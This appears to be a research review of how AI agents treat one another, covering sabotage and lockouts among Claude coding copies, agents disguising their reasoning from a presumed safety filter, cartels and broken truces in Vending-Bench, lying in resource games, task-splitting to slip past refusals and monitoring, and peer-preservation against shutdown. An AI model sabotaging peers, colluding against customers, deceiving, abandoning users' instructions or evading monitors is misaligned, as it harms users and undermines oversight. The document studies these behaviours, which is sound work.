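B's suspicion was wrong at step 2 but right by step 5, because B's own defence gave A a reason to attack. Wendt expects first gestures between strangers to create self-fulfilling expectations in the same way. Two tit-for-tat players also keep retaliating after one accidental defection, but they follow a fixed rule and need no beliefs about each other's motives.

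B can reach the wrong conclusion even if it reasons correctly from the explanations it has considered. Suppose it considers only accidents and a saboteur, and initially gives the saboteur a 10% chance. If accidents would destroy B's work on 10% of attempts and a saboteur would destroy it on 90%, each loss multiplies the odds of sabotage by nine. After two losses, B is 90% sure that a saboteur is responsible.

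Now suppose B also considers an agent with conflicting instructions, which would overwrite B's work as often as a saboteur would. If B initially gives conflicting instructions and an accident a 45% chance each, leaving 10% for sabotage, the same two losses make conflicting instructions 81% likely and sabotage only 18%.

Agents and their operators can break the loop at several points. An operator can tell the agents about each other before they start. After the first loss, B can ask who made the change and why. It can also save a copy of its work and pause, which protects that work without damaging A's. Once the fight has begun, either agent can remove its defences and explain them, or ask a human to decide between the two users' requests.

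Agents sometimes obstruct one another without targeting anyone. When Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity, the agents flooded it with requests, up to 30 times per second, to get their own jobs through. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. When an agent's jobs kept failing, the cause was the combined volume of requests from all the agents, including its own.

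### Three copies and three target languages

Anthropic based its codebase experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. In each episode, three copies of one Claude model shared a machine, and each had to rewrite a Python program in a different language. At first, none of them knew the others were there. The researchers observed each episode for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

Copies of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another out, set up programs that repeatedly stopped the others' work, and disguised their own code. Anthropic sorted the endings into four types:

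- **Force:** one agent takes away the others' access.
- **Passivity:** all agents but one refuse to take part any longer.
- **Truce:** all agents agree on a resolution, for example to stand down.
- **Not settled:** the conflict is still going on when the episode ends.

The models differed greatly in how and when their conflicts ended.

| Model | How the episodes ended |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 98% in a truce, mostly within two hours |
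| Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours, sometimes by force first and a truce later |
| Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all |

The figure for Mythos 5 corresponds to about 118 of 120 episodes, but it describes only how they ended. In some, one agent had already won by force and then gave the others their access back. A high rate of truces therefore doesn't rule out a lot of sabotage beforehand.

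Ending the conflict by force fits the role of enemy, while passivity looks more like a dominance relationship. But a single four-hour episode can't show whether the same agents would return to these roles if they met again.

### How the agents reached a truce

In many of the episodes that ended well, agents concluded that the others were acting on conflicting instructions and not out of malice, the explanation that B overlooked in the example above. They then apologized in project files or in the notes attached to their code changes, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly".

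An apology is easy to write and could be a trick, like the forgiveness that Yellow pretended to offer Blue. An agent gives better evidence of good faith by removing its defences, because this leaves its own work exposed. Asking a human addresses the cause of the conflict, which the agents could not resolve themselves without disappointing at least two of the three users.

Anthropic suspects that success depends partly on whether a model considers how the other agents see the situation and will react. It says Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 escalated because they repeatedly failed to do this. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary how much the agents thought about one another. A model that recognises conflicting instructions sooner may also be more willing to stop for other reasons.

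Concern about the damage from a continuing fight may lead an agent to escalate. A Mythos Preview agent considered removing the others' access and noted that this might harm "real colleagues", but it weighed that harm against an endless fight that would make the program unusable. In the game of Chicken, a larger shared loss gives a driver more reason to swerve. An agent that can disable its opponent has another way to avoid that loss, so the same loss may give it a reason to disable the opponent first.

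### A contest that favoured one agent

In several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to hold a tournament comparing how well the program performed in each language, with the winner keeping the codebase. In one case, the Rust agent proposed the test expecting that Rust would probably win. In its private reasoning, it called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself not to appear to be picking the measure to suit itself. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, accepted the result and stopped following their users' instructions.

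In Simmel's terms, the agents had replaced direct conflict with competition under shared rules. The tournament ended the sabotage, and the losers kept their word even when this set back their own goals. But the agents chose performance as the criterion without asking the users who had assigned the work. A user might have wanted TypeScript because the rest of the team knew it, and a speed test would not measure that familiarity.

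A contest and a request for human help can both count as a truce, but they affect users differently. Asking a human leaves the decision with someone who can weigh all three requests. In the tournament, two agents bargained away goals they had no authority to give up, after a rival proposed a criterion it expected to win on.

### The same conflict by accident

Agents can start such a fight even if their assignments don't conflict. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic describes a case from internal use. A faulty set-up sometimes placed agents solving mathematics problems in the same working directory, where they shared files, tools and a limit on requests. Many stopped the agents they were sharing with, and used decoys and disguised names to try to avoid being stopped themselves.

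Some agents also wrongly assumed that a safety filter was scanning their reasoning for keywords and shutting them down, when other agents were actually stopping them. They decided to disguise their vocabulary to hide their reasoning from the filter.

This case shows that such fights can happen outside an experiment designed to produce them. It also suggests that agents can fight without opposed instructions, since competition for shared resources was enough. Anthropic's automated monitoring found only this one case, so its results don't suggest that such fights are common in ordinary use.

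### Capability and peaceable conduct

Anthropic concludes that a model's capability and its readiness to make peace are separate qualities. Its main evidence is that Mythos models, the most capable in the experiment, often locked the others out before resolving the conflict productively. But the final outcomes suggest the two qualities are more closely related than that, because the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did worst and Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce. Anthropic also trained the newer models differently, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of capability from that of training.

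The results better support the narrower claim that more capable agents can escalate or reach a truce faster. They can take over a machine before the others respond, and they can also settle within two hours a dispute that weaker agents never settle.

Another test in the system card supports Anthropic's view that good conduct in one setting does not guarantee it elsewhere. The researchers took coding sessions in which Claude models had acted destructively, cut each session off just before the destructive action, and let several models continue from there. Mythos 5 acted destructively and bypassed safeguards more often than the older Opus 4.8. Such actions remained rare, at 1–2% of sessions, even though the researchers had chosen sessions likely to provoke them.

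*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), a paper from outside Anthropic, tested whether eight widely used models would share information when doing so brought them no loss and no direct benefit. Each agent needed information that others held. Even when instructed to maximise the group's revenue, some models withheld it. An agent waiting for an answer would find it hard to tell this behaviour from hostility, even though the two agents had no conflict of interest.

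### What identical copies leave untested

Copies of one model tend to react alike. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave a branch of their project the same name. Similarity can make a conflict worse, because three agents that respond to obstruction with the same defence will escalate together. It may also help them make peace, since each copy can estimate how another will read an apology from how it would read one itself. Agents built on different models might misunderstand each other's gestures more often.

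All the episodes also used one kind of task, in which the users' goals were incompatible but the agents could repair most of the damage and hand the decision to a human. A truce would be harder to reach if an early attack destroyed something irreplaceable, or if stopping meant certain defeat. No agent knew about the others at the start, so the experiment does not show how much of the conflict would have been prevented by telling them.

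### The threat of removal

Agents may turn hostile because of the stakes, even when they misunderstand nothing. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told agents in a group discussion that it was a zero-sum game with one winner, and that the losers would "be removed from the platform". The instructions still made the task the first priority. The agents had neutral names and no assigned personalities, and could read all earlier proposals.

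In the main comparison, four agents using different models discussed search questions with a definite answer, open-ended research questions and topics for a persuasive essay. Another language model scored the agents' messages for flattery, inflammatory tone, personal attacks and exaggerated claims about themselves. Ma and colleagues combined these scores into a measure of over-competition. For the two open-ended tasks, they also measured factuality, or how well evidence supported the agents' claims.

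| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | With threat | With threat and fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search: over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Search: accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Research: over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Research: factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Persuasion: over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
| Persuasion: factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

The threat had its largest effect where there was no single correct answer. Agents mostly responded by exaggerating their own merits, and less often with personal attacks. The agents could not damage one another's work, so the experiment measures hostile tone and cannot show whether they would have treated one another as enemies. It also introduced the single winner and the threat of removal together, so its results cannot separate their effects.

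The fair judge was an additional agent that commented on every proposal using task-related criteria such as correctness and clarity. Its comments reduced over-competition on all three tasks and made the open-ended answers more factual, but the agents still did worse on both measures than in an ordinary debate. On the search questions, accuracy fell by half even though the agents over-competed less. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge may have discouraged the guesses that hard searches require.

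Who judged the agents, and how, also affected their behaviour. Over-competition fell when the agents themselves voted on the worst proposal in each round. A judge that favoured certain agents regardless of their answers made them more flattering. The agents adapted to whatever seemed likely to decide the outcome, which is consistent with their hostility depending more on the situation than on a lasting view of the other agents.

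A threat of removal may also encourage attempts at control. Andon Labs tested Claude Fable 5 in a simulated vending business and told the competing agents that only the most profitable would keep operating. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could control the competitor's prices. The plan would have kept the competitor in business as a subordinate. The test compared different models under the same threat, so it doesn't show whether Fable 5 would have made the same plan without the threat.

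### Attacks over shared resources

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a resource game in which agents could take from and eliminate one another. Twenty copies of GPT-5-mini each started with 15 units of productive capacity, 5 of military strength and about five neighbours. Industry and much of the military used up a shared biosphere. If it ran out within 40 turns, everyone lost.

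An attacker wins if it has more military units than its target. Both then lose as many military units as the target had, and the attacker takes one productive unit for each military unit it has left. For example, an attacker with 8 military units against 5 keeps 3 and takes 3 productive units. An agent with no productive capacity is out of the game.

All the agents start with equal strength, so none can win an attack at first. An agent that adds one military unit for protection can immediately defeat a neighbour that has not armed. The neighbour cannot tell whether the unit is for defence or attack, so it has a reason to arm as well. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. The rules alone are enough to produce it here, even if every agent would prefer peace.

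In the first set of 96 runs, attacks almost tripled when agents could see their neighbours' resources. Even so, average survival stayed at 55%, and the share of the biosphere left at the end rose from 3.5% to 22.6%. Without this information, the agents rarely attacked but used up the biosphere in 39 of 48 runs. A low attack count therefore did not mean the agents were managing their common problem well.

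Bhandary and colleagues then let agents that could see their neighbours declare whom they would attack next. The share of runs in which the biosphere collapsed fell from 40% to 7%, but the share of agents that survived also fell, from 65% to 35%. The average number of attacks rose slightly, from 303 to 334 per run. Announcing attacks in advance seems to have helped the group survive while causing more of its members to die.

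The declarations were often unreliable. Agents acted inconsistently with 44% of them without permission to lie, and with 65% when they had permission. Most of these cases were threats they did not carry out or attacks on a different neighbour. Bhandary and colleagues count them all as lies, but an agent may have changed its mind after new developments. Attacks after a promise of peace made up at most about 2% of all declarations, a share that may be low partly because agents seldom promised peace.

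When agents had a record of how truthful each neighbour had been, they broke promises of peace even less often, but the overall rate of false declarations and the number of attacks barely changed. The record also increased the share of the biosphere that remained, from 40% to 54% when agents had no permission to lie and from 46% to 61% when they did.

More information about the shared danger did not reliably help. Agents that started with a large biosphere had 57% of it left at the end when the researchers reported its state to them, compared with 73% when they did not. This contradicts the summary in the paper's abstract. Agents that started with a small biosphere fought less but still used it up in every run.

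All these results come from one small model in a game that rewards successful attacks. The researchers also told the agents, falsely, that they could restore the biosphere. They counted attacks across the whole population, so we cannot tell whether particular pairs became lasting enemies.

### Views of an opponent in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tracked how agents formed views of each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played in pairs as the leaders of two nuclear powers, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Every turn, each model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both models chose simultaneously from a list that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

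The models formed distinct views of one another that largely matched how each had played. Claude described GPT-5.2 as a systematic bluffer, while GPT-5.2 noted that Claude would suddenly escalate when doing so was to its advantage. Claude predicted opponents well in games without a deadline, with an average error of 85 points on a scale that reached 1,000.

GPT-5.2 also misread Claude. Claude usually did what it announced when the stakes were low, but at medium levels of escalation it went further than announced 70% of the time. GPT-5.2 concluded that Claude was bad at controlling itself. Payne regards this as projection, since GPT-5.2 valued restraint and failed to consider that Claude might be exceeding its announcements on purpose. In the saboteur example above, an agent makes the opposite error and sees a plan where there is none.

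A settled view of an opponent can become dangerous when circumstances change. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with a deadline. In one of the games with a deadline, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 of 12 and thought GPT-5.2 was losing resolve because it had not carried out an earlier threat. GPT-5.2 then escalated sharply and won. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference in results.

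Payne also included occasional accidents, in which the program replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only that model. At least one accident happened in 86% of games. The opponent saw the escalation but could not know it was unintended, much like an agent that finds its files gone. Models sometimes tried to exploit their own accidents. Gemini reasoned that its accident had made it look more reckless than it was, and decided to use that reputation to secure territory.

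Recognising an escalation spiral did not always lead Claude to de-escalate. In one game, it saw that each side was mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. In another, it recognised that both sides were in a dangerous spiral but escalated massively because it expected rivals everywhere to exploit any sign of retreat. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after nuclear-level actions.

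No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. The most accommodating option they did choose, a return to the starting position, made up 6.9% of actions. Coding agents did reach truces, but the two cases differ. Payne's models were older and played leaders in scenarios that often made backing down look disastrous. They were also competing for a win, whereas the coding agents could stop and ask a human what to do.

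The design also partly shaped the opponents' views. Payne's prompts described one of the leaders as unpredictable, and the program let memories of ordinary moves fade while keeping major betrayals vivid, so grievances could outlast cooperation for reasons unrelated to the models. Still, it mattered a great deal which models played each other. In the same alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon, while Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of a strategic nuclear strike in a game that lasted 16 turns.

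## Price agreements and broken truces between competing sellers

Competing sellers can end a conflict more easily than the leaders in Payne's nuclear crises, because they can stop competing and charge their customers higher prices. A price agreement of this kind is a truce between the sellers, but it is also collusion against their customers.

### How many sellers can keep a price high

Economists usually start from a model by the nineteenth-century French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Several sellers offer the same product at the same cost, each names a price, and every customer buys from the cheapest. Sellers that tie for the lowest price share the customers equally. In a single round, a seller can win every customer by going slightly below any competing price that is above cost, so prices fall to cost and nobody makes a profit.

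Now suppose that n sellers meet repeatedly and agree on a high price, at which they earn M per round between them. Each gets M/n. A seller that cuts its price by a penny gets almost all of M once. If the others respond with a grim trigger strategy, selling at cost in every later round, it earns nothing after that. With a discount factor of δ, keeping the agreement is at least as good when

M/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ M.

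Dividing by M and multiplying by 1 − δ gives 1/n ≥ 1 − δ, or

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

For example, suppose 100 customers buy in each round, the goods cost 10 and the agreed price is 16, so M = 600.

| Sellers | Profit per round from keeping the price | Approximate one-time profit from undercutting | Lowest δ that sustains the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 600 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 200 | 600 | 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 |
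| 8 | 75 | 600 | 1 − 1/8 = 7/8 |

If δ is the chance of another round, the sellers can expect 1/(1 − δ) rounds, including the current one. The condition therefore requires n sellers to expect at least n rounds. A seller that keeps the agreement collects 1/n of the profit per round, so it needs n rounds to earn what an undercutter takes in one.

Secret price cuts are harder to deter. If the other sellers take k rounds to notice a cut, the undercutter earns M in each of those rounds, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. For three sellers and a delay of seven rounds, the minimum δ rises from 0.667 to about 0.944.

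The agreement also has to include every seller, because one that stays out can take the whole market by charging slightly less than the others. Even when δ is high enough, selling at cost forever is still an equilibrium, so the threshold shows only that a high price can last. Experiments are needed to find out whether sellers reach one.

### From learning algorithms to language models

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple reinforcement-learning algorithms set prices against one another. The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody had told them to collude, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. The researchers then forced one algorithm to cut its price. Its competitor cut prices too, which usually made the original cut unprofitable, and both gradually returned to their earlier prices.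 The high prices therefore depended on how each algorithm responded to the other. The algorithms took hundreds of thousands of simulated rounds to learn this behavior.

Language models need far less practice because their training data already includes text about cartels. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that pricing agents built on GPT-4 quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high the prices went. In *Shall We Team Up* (2024), Wu, Peng and colleagues placed language-model agents in three competitive situations, including a price contest between two firms, without instructing them to cooperate. Cooperation emerged gradually in all three.

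### Matching prices among copies of one model

In 2026, Anthropic put between three and eight agents into a version of Bertrand's game. Each paid the same wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which seller would serve which niche. By round 3, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

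Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents could still see one another's prices on a public listings board, and they matched those prices to the penny.

The agents' messages on the private channel leave little doubt that they had an agreement. The evidence is much weaker without the channel, because sellers' prices can also match when they compete. In Bertrand's model, the fiercest competition leads all sellers to sell at cost. Anthropic calls the matching collusion but does not give the matched price.

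Even a high matching price could arise without any relation between the sellers, because copies of a model often make the same choice independently. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, more than half chose one of the same two kinds of program. If every copy picks 15 as a sensible price for goods that cost 10, all of them will charge 15 without responding to one another. Similarity can also end cooperation. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with messages, Anthropic's agents settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards.

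A researcher could tell these explanations apart by forcing one seller to deviate, as Calvano and colleagues did. Suppose sellers A, B and C all charge 15, and the program lowers A's price to 13 for one round.

| Response of B and C | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| They stay at 15 | The copies choose alike and pay little attention to A |
| They drop to 13 and stay there | They follow the lowest price on the board |
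| They cut their prices for a few rounds, then return to 15 along with A | They punish the deviation and then restore the high price |

The return to 15 matters as much as the cut, because sellers with no understanding between them would also lower their prices to win back customers. First-round prices would also help, because any match before the board shows anything can only come from the sellers thinking alike. Anthropic does not report such a test or how many times it ran the game. The price matching therefore shows that a market of identical agents may not compete properly, but it does not show that the agents had become partners.

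Customers pay the same high price whether the sellers agreed on it or are copies that would have chosen it anyway. But a ban on messages between sellers can break up an agreement only if the sellers need messages to maintain it, and it doesn't affect the copies.

### A simulated year of selling

Different models competed in Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs in which each agent runs a vending machine at the same location. It builds on a single-player test described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to find suppliers, negotiate by email, stock its machine and set prices. An agent that cannot pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row is eliminated. In the arena, agents may also trade and work together, but each gets its own score.

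The single-player prompt makes profit the primary goal and tells the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. The prompt assigns no partners or enemies, so agents that form a cartel have chosen to do so themselves, although the profit goal gives them a strong reason to.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the arena's customers almost always choose the cheapest option, much as buyers do in Bertrand's model. The agents also know when the year ends, which in the simplest version of the theory rules out a cartel. They formed cartels anyway, much as some models in Affonso's experiments cooperated in the final round.

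### Recruiting, threatening and supplying competitors

In an early case, Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its competitors, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, into an agreement to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water, according to the website Claude World. The model wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that it also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this months later in the simulation. It sold chocolate bars at a large markup to competitors that were desperate for stock.

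The same two agents can cooperate on prices while exploiting each other over supplies. The price agreement benefits both only as long as both keep it, whereas overcharging a competitor that has run out of stock requires no cooperation beyond the sale.

Claude Opus 4.8 also fixed prices and agreed with competitors on how to divide the market. In one case, it accepted a proposal, raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%, and later noted that "the collusion held perfectly". It often threatened a price war against agents that undercut the agreed price. It told one of them, Eastport, that Opus 4.8 and a third agent had much deeper reserves and that Eastport would run out of money first. It promised to keep its own prices steady if Eastport restored its prices.

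This is stronger evidence of a relation than matching prices. Opus 4.8 objected to what a particular competitor had done and made its cooperation conditional on a change. But a threat is easy to make in an email, and Andon Labs' example does not show whether Opus 4.8 would have carried it out. The threat also goes beyond ordinary rivalry, because a seller that loses a long price war can drop out of the game.

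Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports on five arena games in which Claude Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 proposed every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted some invitations, and GPT-5.5 accepted none. All three faced the same customers and were trying to make money, so the payoffs alone cannot explain their different roles. The models seem to have brought different habits to the games. Five games against the same two competitors cannot show whether Fable 5 would have treated every competitor this way.

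Andon Labs also ran 24 of its other business simulations. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Part of the difference may come from Fable 5 sending about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8. Even allowing for this, Fable 5 wrote about coordination more than twice as often.

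In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Its plan to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies would have restricted that competitor more than a cartel. A cartel member can leave and cut its prices, but a seller that gets its stock from a competitor may have to charge what that competitor wants.

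Fable 5 still finished behind both competitors. GPT-5.5 may have benefited from its refusals, since it could undercut any price the other two agreed on.

### The truces that Opus 5 broke

Andon Labs next tested Claude Opus 5 in six arena games against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six. *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir* (Miranda, 2026) reports that Opus 5 rejected collusion on ethical grounds at first but eventually gave in. It once suggested that the sellers divide the products between them instead of fixing prices, and reasoned that this would not be an anticompetitive agreement.

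Dividing the products has much the same effect as fixing prices, because customers can buy each product from only one seller. It also makes cheating easier to spot, since a competitor breaks the agreement as soon as it stocks a product assigned to another seller. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) notes that Opus 5 had identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. A model can evidently identify a rule and still look for an arrangement that it can describe as something other than a violation.

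As a wholesaler, Opus 5 also offered competitors discounts on bulk purchases if they kept to the agreed retail prices. A seller that cut its prices would then lose the discount as well as provoke a price war. GPT-5.6 Sol refused and repeatedly reported Opus 5 to the simulation's management.

Opus 5 itself often broke the agreements. It promised Kimi K3 that their pact would last all year, broke it after 12 days without saying so, and admitted this a week later. In another game, it sent an email with the subject "Let's stop the price war" (in Miranda's Spanish, "Paremos la guerra de precios") while planning to keep cutting prices on its most profitable products.

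The week of silence matters in theory because Kimi K3 could not respond to the change if it did not notice it. In the earlier example, a seven-day delay raised the threshold for three sellers from 0.667 to 0.944. The silence also matters morally because Opus 5 was benefiting from Kimi K3's restraint that week without offering its own.

Over the six games, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two, and Kimi K3 broke one. These totals do not show how reliable each model was, because they do not account for how many agreements each one made. If Opus 5 made many more agreements than the others, it may not have broken a much larger share of them. GPT-5.6 Sol refused the wholesale offer and reported the seller that made it, but it must have entered at least two agreements, since it broke two.

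GPT-5.6 Sol came out ahead in the arena, even though Opus 5 broke truces and paid customers $8.54 in refunds, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's $655. The record balance of $11,182 that Miranda attributes to a victory over competitors is Opus 5's average from the single-player test, where it had no other vending agents to collude with or betray.

### Newer models that refused to collude

In September 2026, Andon Labs tested the newer models Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 against one another. Andon Labs reported in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that none of them colluded.

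| Claude model | Competitors | Arena games | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 5 | Proposed all the cartels |
| Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 | 6 | Proposed or joined cartels in every game |
| Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 | 4 | Considered and rejected collusion about 30 times |

The competitors changed along with the Claude model, so they could explain some of the difference. Opus 5.5 might have faced fewer tempting offers than Opus 5 did. But it considered collusion about thirty times, which suggests that it rejected the idea rather than overlooked it. Playing Opus 5.5 against a model that readily proposes cartels, such as Fable 5, would be a harder test.

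GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and finished with an average of $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. A model can therefore do well in the arena without a cartel. All three models still deceived suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen do so. Grok 4.7 also lied to its competitors.

### What training can explain

Opus 4.8 looked like a turning point when Andon Labs tested it in May 2026. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had formed cartels, lied about paying refunds and used supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 still formed cartels, but fewer than before, and Andon Labs found no instance of the earlier models' deception or power-seeking.

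A change in training could explain this improvement. It may have stopped Opus 4.8 from lying and from controlling competitors through their supplies, while only reducing its price-fixing. The claim that training removed the misconduct is consistent with Andon Labs' findings only if "misconduct" excludes cartels. In later simulations, Opus 4.8 still fixed prices in 4 of 12 runs.

Opus 4.8's poor performance may also explain the smaller number of cartels. It accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and it sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers. A model that runs its own machine badly may also be worse at organising its competitors.

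Opus 4.8 may also have had trouble remembering its agreements. At its highest reasoning setting, it wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, filled its context more often, and had to compress its record of events more than twice as often. A seller that has forgotten the details of an agreement cannot easily tell who has broken it. Opus 4.8 earned more at a lower reasoning setting, where it could remember events for longer. If it also formed more cartels at that setting, poor memory would explain the lower number at the highest setting better than improved values would.

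Opus 4.8 also gave different reasons for refusing to collude than older models did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written that ethics mattered more than short-term gains from collusion, whereas Opus 4.8 seemed more concerned about a penalty. In one case, it called an agreement "risky and probably against the rules". In another, it noted that the simulation had a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, concluded that price coordination was allowed, and went ahead. A model that refuses in order to avoid punishment may collude when it expects none. A model's written reasons are imperfect evidence of why it acts, but in these two cases they match what it did.

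Knowing that it is in a simulation can affect a model's choices in a similar way. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 often knew they were in one, and Fable 5 used this to justify withholding money from customers. Andon Labs suggests that models misbehave if their training rewards it, but look for justifications to avoid thinking of themselves as bad. The arena games cannot test this explanation directly because they compare finished models that differ in many ways. Researchers would have to train models that differ only in their rewards and then let them compete.

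An improvement in one release may not carry over to the next. Deceptive negotiation and attempts to control competitors returned in Fable 5 less than two weeks after Andon Labs reported that Opus 4.8 showed neither. Opus 5.5 then reversed Opus 4.8's pattern by refusing to join cartels but still lying to suppliers. Honesty towards suppliers and refusal to collude therefore appear to be separate habits.

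## What these relations do to safety

Opus 5.5 refused to fix prices with GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7. A test of Opus 5.5 alone could not have shown this, because price-fixing requires at least two sellers. Developers still run most safety tests on one model at a time. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, August 2026) reports only two exceptions in AI companies' system cards: Vending-Bench Arena and some basic tests of group abilities in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.

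### Harms that a test of one agent can miss

Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) describes a study by Anthropic and the research programme MATS. On all 12 simulated tasks, teams of agents got better business results than single agents but behaved less ethically. In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from new loans. A single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it considered this predatory lending, and proposed financial-health programmes instead. A team designed a strategy aimed at people in low-income areas. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business results and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

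The researchers blame the division of labour. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider the whole problem. Some also ignored emails from agents that raised ethical concerns, or left those agents out of later conversations. The gap between teams and single agents was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5 than with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, so teams do not always behave much worse than their members would alone.

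Dividing a task can also hide its purpose. Anderson describes a hacking group that split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents. This got the campaign past the model's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines groups of AI agents that compete for resources, pass work along a chain or combine their judgements into one decision. According to the conference version, *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, the agents, without being told to, coordinated in ways that resembled collusion, conformed, deferred to authority and failed to keep to their roles. The researchers conclude that safeguards on individual agents alone cannot prevent these failures, and recommend changing the mechanisms through which agents interact.

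### Which roles lead to which harms

Hammond and colleagues divide failures among agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

| Harm | What happens | Roles that contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with shared goals fail to cooperate | No settled roles, or subordinates that follow a mistaken superior |
| Conflict | Agents with different goals fail to cooperate | Enemies, or rivals that stop respecting limits |
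| Collusion | Agents cooperate where they should not | Partners, or subordinates that help a superior do wrong |

Ending one harm may cause another. When coding agents settled their conflict with a tournament, the losers abandoned their users' instructions.

Partnership is a risk wherever safety depends on agents acting independently, for example when one agent checks another's work. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of violations. Together they will miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if the second always agrees with the first. Copies of one model may agree without any partnership, which is one reason Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family.

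*Agentic Microphysics* (2026) points out that classifying harms by type does not show which interaction rules, information or mix of agents are enough to cause collusion. Researchers have to vary these conditions to find out.

### Models that protect other models

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested whether a model would protect another agent from shutdown without being told to. They placed eight models in scenarios at a fictional company, OpenBrain. Each model had to evaluate another agent or manage the server that held that agent's weights, and following the company's rules would lead to the agent's shutdown. In one scenario, the rules required the model to give a C to an agent that lost money, and any agent with a C would be shut down.

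In *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same team, the model learned about its peer from a memory file that summarised 47 rounds of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The file gave the peer a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 if the history was cooperative, 5.2 if it was mixed and 2.1 if it was uncooperative.

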